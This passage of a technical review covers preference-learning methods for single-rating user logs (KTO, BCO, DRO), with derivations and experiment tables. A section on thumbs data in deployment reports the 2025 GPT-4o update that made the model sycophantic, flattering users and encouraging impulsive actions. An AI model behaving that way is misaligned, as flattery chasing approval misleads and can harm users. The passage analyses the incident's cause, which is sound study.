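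In the definition, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. If training raises the probability of liked responses in a crude way that also moves the policy far from the reference, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Measuring the divergence properly would mean sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, so that a request for a cover letter might go with an answer about tax. With $m$ examples, and the last prompt taking the first response, the estimate is

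$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

All examples in a batch share the same baseline, $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't estimate it from prompts paired with their own responses, because people often picked those responses as especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and that replacing negative values with zero biases it further upward while reducing its variance. They don't pass gradients through $z_0$, for stability, and say that it serves only to control where the loss flattens out.

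Let $u=\tau(\ell-z_0)$. The gradient from a thumbs-up pushes the response's log-probability up with strength $\lambda_D\tau\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, and the gradient from a thumbs-down pushes it down with $\lambda_U$ in place of $\lambda_D$. The product $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ peaks at one quarter when the log-ratio $\ell$ equals the reference point $z_0$ and shrinks on both sides, so $z_0$ changes the size of the push but not its direction. With the squared residual of the previous section, the push reverses once the log-ratio passes the value that makes the residual zero.

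The weights do more of a baseline's work than $z_0$ does. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, $z_0$ is zero, and the pushes are in the ratio $\lambda_D$ to $-\lambda_U$. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from ratings of 1 and 0 gives pushes in the ratio $1-b$ to $-b$. The weights therefore act like a shared baseline of

$$b=\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

Both weights are 1 by default. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_Dn_D/(\lambda_Un_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. When this ratio is 1, $b$ equals the share of thumbs-up in the log. In a log with 75% thumbs-up, the recommended range gives a baseline $b$ between 0.67 and 0.75 for every prompt.

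### KTO against training on comparisons

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a liked and a disliked response, then used KTO to train seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on the individual responses. GPT-4 judged the outputs. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters.

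In another experiment, they trained a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-rated responses. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
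| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by about four points, so most of its lead over DPO had other causes. The version with one response per prompt most closely resembles a user log, and it still did well on half the data. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, a Mistral model trained with this version won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's own responses, while DPO won 60.0%. Each margin of error was over three points, so the result is better read as a tie, though KTO used 72% less data than when it had all the responses.

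KTO also worked with unbalanced ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the liked responses before training Llama 7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. The resulting model still outperformed the one trained with DPO.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. The scaled log-ratio $\tau\ell$ serves as the score of a classifier that predicts whether a response got a thumbs-up. The loss is

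$$-\log\sigma(\tau\ell-\delta)\ \text{ after a thumbs-up},\qquad -\log\sigma(\delta-\tau\ell)\ \text{ after a thumbs-down}.$$

The reward shift $\delta$ is the midpoint between the average score of the liked responses and the average score of the disliked ones. Jung and colleagues smooth it with a moving average during training.

They justify the loss by showing that it is always larger than the DPO loss, so pushing it down also limits the DPO loss. Take a liked response $y_w$ and a disliked response $y_l$ to the same prompt, and let $a=\tau\ell(x,y_w)-\delta$ and $b=\delta-\tau\ell(x,y_l)$. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(a+b)=\log(1+e^{-a-b})$, and $\delta$ cancels in the sum. The BCO loss for the pair is

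$$\log\left[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\right]=\log\left[1+e^{-a-b}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}\right],$$

which is larger because of the two extra terms. They are smallest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the pair's own two scores. The best shift therefore depends on the prompt, and BCO's single $\delta$ is an approximation forced by the lack of a second response.

BCO and KTO also differ when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users like a response. With equal weights and a fixed $z_0$, KTO's average value is $0.4+0.2\,\sigma(u)$, which keeps growing with the log-ratio, so only the majority's preference determines the optimum. The BCO loss for that response is lowest at a finite score, where $\sigma(\tau\ell-\delta)=0.6$.

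Jung and colleagues also object that KTO doesn't let its reference point go below zero. As the policy learns, its average log-ratio on responses from the reference policy has to fall below zero, and they argue that KTO's limit hinders this learning. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. On two comparison datasets, BCO mostly matched DPO, while KTO generally did worse than DPO. On HelpSteer2, where human raters score each response for helpfulness, they counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. There, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the small ones.

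This seems to contradict the last row of the table above, where a logarithm like BCO's made KTO much worse. Neither comparison is quite fair to the other method. The one in the table kept KTO's own reference point instead of BCO's. Jung and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, apart from the number of passes, although Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO.

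### Two prompts and one baseline

The main objection to KTO came from Richemond and colleagues, who wrote that it assumes a constant partition function for all the prompts in a batch. KTO's own reasoning shows where the assumption enters. Ethayarajh and colleagues suppose that people judge a response against everything they have seen, so the reference point should be the optimal policy's reward averaged over all prompts. Call it $\bar r$. Subtracting it from $r=\tau\ell^*+V^*(x)$, where $\ell^*$ is the optimal policy's log-ratio, gives

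$$r(x,y)-\bar r=\tau\big(\ell^*(x,y)-\overline{\mathrm{KL}}\big)+\big(V^*(x)-\overline{V^*}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over prompts. KTO's loss keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term is zero for every prompt only if all prompts have the same $V^*$, which is also the condition under which Richemond and colleagues find that a single baseline would give the optimal policy.

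Suppose users send two prompts equally often. One asks for a synonym, and the reference policy earns a thumbs-up 90% of the time. The other asks for help with an obscure software bug, and it earns one 10% of the time. With $\tau=0.5$, the formula for 0/1 ratings gives

$$V^*_{\text{easy}}=0.5\log(0.1+0.9\,e^2)\approx0.95,\qquad V^*_{\text{hard}}=0.5\log(0.9+0.1\,e^2)\approx0.25.$$

Half of all ratings are thumbs-up, so KTO's default weights act like a baseline of 0.5 on both prompts.

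| | Synonym (90%) | Software bug (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up minus $V^*$ | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Thumbs-up minus shared baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in probability using $V^*$ | ×1.09 | ×4.51 |
| Change in probability using shared baseline | ×2.72 | ×2.72 |

With the right baselines, a thumbs-up on the software bug would give a push about 17 times as strong as one on the synonym, but the shared baseline makes the two pushes equal. Good synonym answers already have 90% of the probability, so they can't all become 2.72 times as likely. A logged answer can do so only by taking probability from equally good answers. On the software bug, multiplying by 2.72 would raise the success rate from 10% to 27%, below the optimal 45%.

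The last row comes from putting 0.5 into the formula for the optimal policy. KTO's loss has no such fixed target, but it starts by pushing equally on the two prompts, and nothing in it later corrects for difficulty. The baseline error would cancel out if averaged over many fresh responses from the current policy, but a fixed log doesn't contain them.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the rough reference point by arguing that people don't see everything a model might write either, and that they give too much weight to responses they rated recently. They also prove that, with the reference point fixed, adding a prompt-dependent constant to the reward changes how people value the responses but not the optimal policy or the predicted preferences, so comparisons alone can't determine those values. This is a fair point about satisfaction, but training changes only the responses, so anyone aiming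 for the optimal policy still needs to subtract the prompt's general reward level.

KTO's good results don't resolve the objection because the experiments don't test differences in difficulty between prompts. Splitting a comparison produces one liked and one disliked response, so every prompt has a success rate of about 50% in the data. The version with one response per prompt keeps one of the two at random, which preserves those odds.

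An earlier version of the BCO paper comes closer. Jung and colleagues simulated a user log from GPT-3.5's UltraFeedback responses, counting only the top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. Chat prompts had a balanced mix of ratings, while question-answering tasks had far fewer thumbs-up. To correct for this, they trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the rating would be positive, and weighted each thumbs-down by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. If the predicted odds are 9 to 1 for the synonym prompt, a thumbs-down there counts nine times as much. At the start of training, this balances the upward and downward pushes on each prompt, as subtracting the prompt's mean rating would.

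The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and measured how often its responses beat GPT-3.5's. The model won 12.2% of the time with the plain classification loss, 13.8% with the reward shift added, and 16.2% with the prompt weights added as well. These differences are small and come from one small model, but they favour adjusting for the prompt. The 2025 revision of the paper defines BCO without the weights. Richemond and colleagues saw a similar gain with their own method. Their trained model beat its starting model in 76.6% of comparisons when the value could vary within a batch, and in 72.1% when the whole batch shared one value.

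Old data can hurt for other reasons. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions with KTO and two other methods. Training on fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those from a fixed dataset. They closed the gap by regularly updating the reference model to match the policy and limiting how much individual tokens could influence training, provided the logged responses were likely enough under the reference model to begin with. Both changes keep KTO's shared reference point.

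### Thumbs data in deployment

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

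On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explaining that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

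Before the update launched, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

OpenAI used the ratings as a reward for newly sampled responses, so a missing normalizer didn't cause this, and a better baseline wouldn't have prevented it. Suppose 90% of users would approve of a flattering review of their business plan and 60% would approve of a frank one. Subtracting $V^*(x)$ lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the gap stays at 0.3. At $\tau=0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery over frankness by $e^{0.3/0.5}\approx1.82$, no matter how accurately the baseline measures the prompt's difficulty.

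## Direct Reward Optimisation: fitting the policy and the value together, 2024

KTO and BCO use one baseline for many prompts. In May 2024, Richemond and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced it with a value network that predicts a baseline for each prompt. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains the policy and the value network together on the squared residual, which is minimised at the optimal policy and $V^*$. DRO beat KTO in their experiments. But the dataset had four scored responses per prompt, so the experiments don't show how well a value network does when each prompt has only one.

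### The loss and its minimum

At the exact solution the residual is zero for every response, so DRO squares it and minimises the average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts in the log and $\mu$ is the sampling policy. This is the one-step loss from path consistency learning, although Richemond and colleagues cite soft Q-learning as their precedent instead.

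There are two other ways to train on a log. One is to sample new responses from the current policy, which is slow and requires a way to score them. The other is importance sampling, which weights each logged response by $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ to correct for its having come from a different policy, $\mu$. These ratios vary enormously for long texts, and whoever holds the log may not know $\mu$. $\mu$ determines which responses appear in DRO's loss, but the formula doesn't contain its probabilities.

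The main theoretical result, Theorem 1, has two parts. The first is that $(\pi^*,V^*)$ minimises the loss. The loss is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero at $(\pi^*,V^*)$ because every residual is zero there.

The second part is that no other pair does as well, provided that $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce the same responses. Suppose some pair $(\tilde\pi,\tilde V)$ also has zero loss. Its residual must then be zero for every response that $\mu$ can produce, and therefore for every response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce. Solving for the policy gives

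$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\tilde V(x))/\tau}.$$

These probabilities must add up to one:

$$1=e^{-\tilde V(x)/\tau}\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}=e^{(V^*(x)-\tilde V(x))/\tau}.$$

So $\tilde V(x)=V^*(x)$, and then $\tilde\pi=\pi^*$.

The theorem simplifies training by removing the need to compute $V$ from $\pi$ or force the two to agree. The two networks can have separate parameters, and minimising the loss is enough to make them agree. The policy's probabilities automatically sum to one, and this constraint distinguishes $V^*$ from every other possible baseline.

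### When the log misses some responses

The condition on $\mu$ matters in the cover letter example, where the reference policy opens half of its letters formally and half casually. If the logged letters came from an older model that always opened formally, the loss would include no casual letters, and the policy could give them whatever probability the formal letters left over.

With $\tau=0.5$, the formal letters contribute $0.5\times(0.65+0.35\,e^2)\approx1.62$ to the partition function. A policy with zero residuals therefore gives them a total probability of $1.62\,e^{-V/0.5}$, where $V$ is the baseline. Any baseline of at least 0.24 keeps this total at or below one and achieves zero loss.

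| Baseline | Formal letters | Casual letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.41 (the true $V^*$) | 71% | 29% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 78% |

The loss does not prevent the baseline from being too high. Such a baseline fits the log perfectly but moves the model toward casual letters, which users mostly dislike.

Language models meet the condition in theory, because they give every possible text a nonzero probability. In practice, chatbots often discard the least likely tokens when they sample, and a log contains only a minute fraction of the responses a model could write. The theorem describes the average over unlimited data, so on a finite log the result depends on how well the networks generalise from one prompt and response to others.

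### The two gradients

Write $\ell_i$ for the log-ratio of logged response $y_i$, and

$$\delta_i=r_i-V_\phi(x_i)-\tau\,\ell_i$$

for its residual, where $\phi$ are the parameters of the value network and $\theta$ those of the policy. The loss on the data is $\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i^2$. The reference policy doesn't change, so the gradient of $\ell_i$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$, and the chain rule gives

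$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\delta_i\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(x_i),\qquad
\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\sum_i\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

As in path consistency learning, a positive residual raises both the baseline for the prompt and the probability of the response.

Suppose a cover letter has a thumbs-up and a baseline of 0.41. At the start of training, its log-ratio is zero and the residual is 0.59, so training makes the letter more likely. The residual reaches zero when the letter is 3.24 times as likely as under the reference policy. If other updates have already made it 4 times as likely, the residual is $1-0.41-0.5\log4\approx-0.10$, and the next update makes the letter less likely despite the thumbs-up.

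To compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, split the residual into its two parts and use $\ell\,\nabla\ell=\tfrac12\nabla\ell^2$:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\sum_i\left[\left(r_i-V_\phi(x_i)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i^2\right].$$

The first term has the form of a policy gradient with a baseline. The baseline's effect doesn't average to zero, because the responses come from $\mu$ rather than the current policy. Richemond and colleagues stress that leaving out $V$ would therefore bias the policy.

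The second term penalises the squared log-ratio instead of the KL divergence used in the usual objective. The gradient of the divergence is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ell\,\nabla\log\pi]$. The gradient of the squared penalty replaces the average over $\pi$ with an average over $\mu$, so the two gradients agree only when $\mu=\pi$.

The squared penalty is the right one for logged data. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, compared squared and KL penalties on a small problem with an exactly computable optimal policy. They drew responses from the reference policy, which stayed fixed during training. A policy gradient with a KL penalty generally failed to reach the optimal policy, while a close relative of the DRO loss converged to it.

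### DRO-V, step by step

Richemond and colleagues call their main algorithm DRO-V, where V stands for value. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $B$ records at random from the log, each with a prompt, a response and a reward.
2. Compute the probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy, and take the log-ratio $\ell_i$.
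3. Run the value network on each prompt to get $V_\phi(x_i)$.
4. Compute the residual $\delta_i$.
5. Compute the policy's gradient and divide it by $\tau$, which gives $-\frac1B\sum_i\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$.
6. Compute the value network's gradient, $-\frac1B\sum_i\delta_i\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(x_i)$.
7. Pass both gradients to the optimiser, which updates the two networks.

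Only the policy is used after training. The algorithm needs no reward model and generates no text during training, but it must keep a second network in memory and train it.

Step 5 divides by $\tau$ because the residual is less sensitive to the policy than to the baseline. Raising the baseline by 0.1 changes the residual by 0.1, whereas raising the log-ratio by 0.1 changes it by only $0.1\tau$. When $\tau$ is small, plain gradient descent adjusts the baseline much faster than the policy. Schulman and colleagues encountered the same imbalance on Atari games, where a weight of $1/\tau$ on the value error made training unstable. When the responses come from the current policy, dividing by $\tau$ turns the average policy update into the ordinary policy gradient.

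Richemond and colleagues report that the division worked better in practice, but their results do little to explain why. Their main experiments set $\tau=1$, so the division changes nothing. They also used the optimiser AdaFactor, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size and so should cancel most of any constant factor.

Anyone implementing DRO from the paper should rederive the formulas. The printed algorithm omits the factor of $\tau$ from the penalty on the squared log-ratio. This makes no difference at $\tau=1$, but at any other setting the policy and the value network would be trained for different temperatures. An appendix also gives the value the wrong sign in the basic identity, which should read $r=V^*+\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

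### DRO-P: training without a value network

The value network adds memory and computation, so Richemond and colleagues also tried to remove it. For a given policy, the baseline with the smallest squared error is the average of what it has to predict:

$$V^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r-\tau\ell\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward of the response $y$ and $\ell$ is its log-ratio.

Substituting this into the loss leaves the average squared distance from a mean, which is a variance:

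$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\left(r-\tau\ell\right)\right].$$

Under the optimal policy, $r-\tau\ell$ equals $V^*(x)$ for every response to the prompt, so its variance is zero. Tang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DRO, prove that no other policy makes this variance zero if $\mu$ can produce the same responses as the reference policy.

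Estimating a variance takes at least two samples. With two independent responses to the same prompt, half the squared difference is an unbiased estimate, and the loss becomes

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\tau(\ell_1-\ell_2)\right)^2\right].$$

(The paper uses ½ instead of ¼, which doesn't change where the minimum is.) This loss is REBEL's squared loss with a fixed reference policy. It becomes the IPO loss if a recorded preference replaces the reward difference. Removing the value network therefore gives a loss that compares two responses, as REBEL and IPO do.

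With one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues take the variance across the batch instead, although every response in the batch answers a different prompt. They call this version DRO-P, where P stands for policy. The batch variance is, on average, too large. By the law of total variance it is made up of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_y(r-\tau\ell)\right]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\left(V^\pi(x)\right)}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

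DRO should minimise only the first part. The second penalises the policy for differences between prompts. The synonym prompt and the software bug from the previous section have $V^*$ of 0.95 and 0.25. For these two prompts, the optimal policy brings the first part to zero but leaves the second at $0.35^2\approx0.12$, so training can reduce the total by moving away from the optimal policy. DRO-P therefore assumes, as KTO does, that one baseline fits every prompt in the batch.

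The printed DRO-P update differs from this loss in two ways. It uses the raw reward, whereas the derivative of the variance uses the reward minus its batch average. This difference matters little when the rewards average zero, as they did in the experiments. The update also makes the penalty on the log-ratios twice as strong as the loss implies.

DRO-P didn't collapse in training and could beat the starting model, but it did worse than DRO-V. Richemond and colleagues give no win rates for DRO-P.

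### The comparison with KTO

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-rated responses that also appears in the KTO and BCO papers. For each of 63,967 prompts, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) picked four models at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, Bard and several versions of Llama. Each model answered the prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Richemond and colleagues split the dataset into records of one prompt, one response and one score, and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1.

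The experiments used two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older family of Google models in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the response. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, and these starting versions served as the reference policies. The smaller model trained for 40,000 steps of 32 records, which took 21 hours, and the larger one for 20,000 steps, which took two days. If training used the whole dataset, the smaller model saw each record about five times.

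KTO needs thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels instead of scores, so Richemond and colleagues labelled a response thumbs-up if its score was above the average of its batch, and thumbs-down otherwise. They tried three temperatures for KTO and kept the best, $\tau=5$, but ran DRO-V at $\tau=1$ without a search.

Richemond and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 to judge pairs of answers on helpfulness and on how well they fulfilled the request. They report win rates over five sets of 1,000 test prompts, with the standard deviation across the sets.

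| Comparison (first model's win rate) | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% ± 0.3 | 81.5% ± 1.0 |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% ± 0.7 | 78.2% ± 0.7 |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

DRO-V won at both model sizes, by margins far too large to come from the choice of test prompts. The standard deviations don't measure how much retraining from a different random start would change the results. DRO-V's lead was smaller on the larger model. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but the table gives no reason to expect a big advantage on a 70-billion-parameter model.

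Each result comes from the checkpoint with the highest win rate against the starting model, out of those saved every 2,000 steps. The paper doesn't mention using separate prompts for choosing the checkpoint, so the win rates may be slightly too high for both methods.

The paper also prints eight pairs of answers from the larger models and describes them as representative. Richemond and colleagues find the DRO-V answers slightly more helpful and focused. Most of them are also longer, and language models used as judges often favour longer answers. When asked whether a book review was good or bad, the KTO model answered "Good Review", while the DRO-V model wrote a long paragraph that called the tone positive and the sentiment ambivalent. The paper gives no average lengths, so readers can't tell how much of DRO-V's lead comes from length.

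### Which design choices mattered

Richemond and colleagues varied several settings on the smaller model and measured the win rate against the starting model each time. Separating the policy and value networks had the largest effect. In the one-network version, the logits of the policy also served as the value outputs. These runs lasted only 10,000 steps.

| Networks | Baseline | Win rate against the starting model |
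|---|---|---|
| Separate | One per prompt | 76.6% |
| Separate | One for the whole batch | 72.1% |
| Shared | One for the whole batch | 57.6% |
| Shared | One per prompt | 55.5% |

In a direct comparison, the version with separate networks and a baseline per prompt beat its shared-network counterpart 74.7% of the time. The cause may be that the overall level of a pretrained model's logits is arbitrary, and correcting it disturbs the layers that determine the word choice. The arbitrary level probably also caused problems for Guo and colleagues. Richemond and colleagues didn't test a shared network with a small, separate output layer for the value, so their result is stronger evidence against reusing the logits than against sharing in general.

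With separate networks, a baseline per prompt added 4.5 points. Because nothing else changed, this is the paper's most direct evidence that a prompt-specific value helps. In a direct comparison, the version with a baseline per prompt won 54.9% of the time. One passage describes the choice as one value per token rather than per prompt, but the paper does not explain how several values would enter a loss that contains a single $V(x)$.

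The same table suggests that most of DRO-V's lead over KTO comes from something other than its per-prompt baseline. With a single baseline for the whole batch, DRO-V still won 72.1% of the time after 10,000 steps, compared with 67.5% for KTO at its best checkpoint and temperature. This version has no more information about a prompt's difficulty than KTO, but it does learn from the exact scores.

The learning rates mattered less.

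| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed for both networks | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Changed for the value network only | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

In the second row, the policy kept the default learning rate of 0.0001. Faster learning in the value network helped slightly, which agrees with what Nachum and colleagues found for Trust-PCL. Most of these differences are small, and the paper gives no error estimates for them.

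Temperature had a larger effect.

| $\tau$ | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

DRO-V had a higher win rate at its worst temperature than KTO had at its best. But KTO did best at the highest temperature tested, so an even higher one might have improved it further, and the paper reports no search over KTO's learning rate.

DRO-V's win rate of 76.6% at $\tau=5$ is surprisingly high. If the scores of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with the rescaled dataset's standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy shifts that curve upward by $1/\tau$. With a judge that always picks the higher-scoring answer, the optimal policy would beat the starting model about 76% of the time at $\tau=1$ but only 56% at $\tau=5$. The trained model had therefore probably moved much further from the starting model than the optimal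 policy does.

There are several possible reasons. The code may omit $\tau$, as the printed algorithm does, or the sampling settings in the evaluation may have exaggerated small differences between the models. Many of the logged responses may also have come from models much stronger than T5, so that making them more likely helped almost regardless of their scores. Whatever the reason, a high win rate isn't evidence that the value network had found $V^*$.

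### How far UltraFeedback is from a log of thumbs

DRO's main appeal is that it can learn from one response per prompt, but the experiments use UltraFeedback, which has four. Richemond and colleagues note that several of their records may share a prompt, so the value network could learn the general level of a prompt's scores from several examples. In a log of everyday conversations, it would have to estimate that level from other people's prompts, a harder task that the experiments don't test. Training could also have compared the four responses directly, without a value network, but the paper doesn't test DRO against such a method.

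The scores differ from users' ratings too. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, showing it all four answers at once to keep its standards consistent. A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has seen only one answer. They also had GPT-4 give each answer an overall score without showing it the others, and the DRO paper doesn't specify which of the scores it used. DRO-V was trained only on graded scores, which carry more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

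KTO needed thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, and assigning them by comparing each answer's score with the batch average put it at a disadvantage. An answer barely above the average received the same label as an excellent one. The average also varied between batches, by roughly 0.18 standard deviations with 32 records, so a middling answer could get a thumbs-up in one batch and a thumbs-down in the next. The threshold also didn't depend on the prompt. If all four models struggled with a question, even their best answer could get a thumbs-down, though a user might have been grateful for it. A fairer test would give both methods the same binary labels, with DRO-V treating them as rewards of 1 and 0.

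The training data was also entirely off-policy from the beginning, because T5 wasn't among the 17 models that generated the responses. In a company's own log, most responses come from recent versions of the model it wants to improve, which should make the problem easier.

Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models. Later papers have added little evidence about the value network. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparisons, partly because it has no open implementation. The method labelled DRO in *ShiQ* (2025) is a variance loss that trains only the policy. In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), Faye, Azzag and Lebbah did train a value network alongside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, again on UltraFeedback. They report that the policy drifted further and further from the reference.

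## How an error in the value estimate biases the policy

Every value network makes errors, and in DRO these errors change the policy that training produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an error in the baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change the average direction of the updates. If the dataset covers every response the reference policy can produce, a low baseline in DRO keeps the policy too close to the reference, and a high one moves it too far away. Real datasets contain only a few of the possible responses, so a high baseline moves probability to responses nobody has rated. With one response per prompt, the value network can also memorise the ratings, which leaves the policy nothing to learn.

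### Why the source of the responses matters

A policy gradient update multiplies the reward minus the baseline by $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. If the responses come from the policy itself, this direction averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

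A baseline that depends only on the prompt does not change the average update, but it can reduce or increase the noise, depending on how good the baseline is.

For logged responses, the average runs over the sampling policy $\mu$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is generally not zero. Let the value network's error be $e(x)=V(x)-V^*(x)$, and write $\ell$ for the log-ratio. DRO's average policy update for a prompt is then

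$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[(r-V^*-\tau\ell)\,\nabla\log\pi\right]-e(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\nabla\log\pi\right].$$

The second term equals $e(x)\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$. It pushes the policy away from the model that generated the logged responses when the baseline is too high, and pulls the policy toward that model when the baseline is too low. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for a constant baseline in a plain policy gradient.

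The extra term does not depend on which responses users liked. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero on-policy, but off-policy it is nonzero and trains the model to imitate whatever produced the responses.

The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of the reference model. If the logged responses also came from the reference model, $\pi$ initially matches the sampler $\mu$, so $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. An error in the baseline therefore doesn't bias the expected gradient at first, but the bias grows as the policy moves away from the sampler.

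Importance sampling would remove this bias, but its weights vary too much on long texts. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) studies a broad class of off-policy updates and shows which ones leave the optimal policy unchanged once training has reached it. With a KL penalty, an update does this only if it weights whole responses by importance or uses a baseline that equals $V^*(x)$ at the optimum.

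### The policy that a fixed wrong baseline produces

Richemond and colleagues work out what happens if $V$ stays fixed at a wrong value and only the policy trains. Their Proposition 1 describes the resulting policy, $\pi_V$, and bounds its distance from $\pi^*$.

Take one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_y\mu(y)\,\delta(y)^2,\qquad \delta(y)=r(y)-V-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

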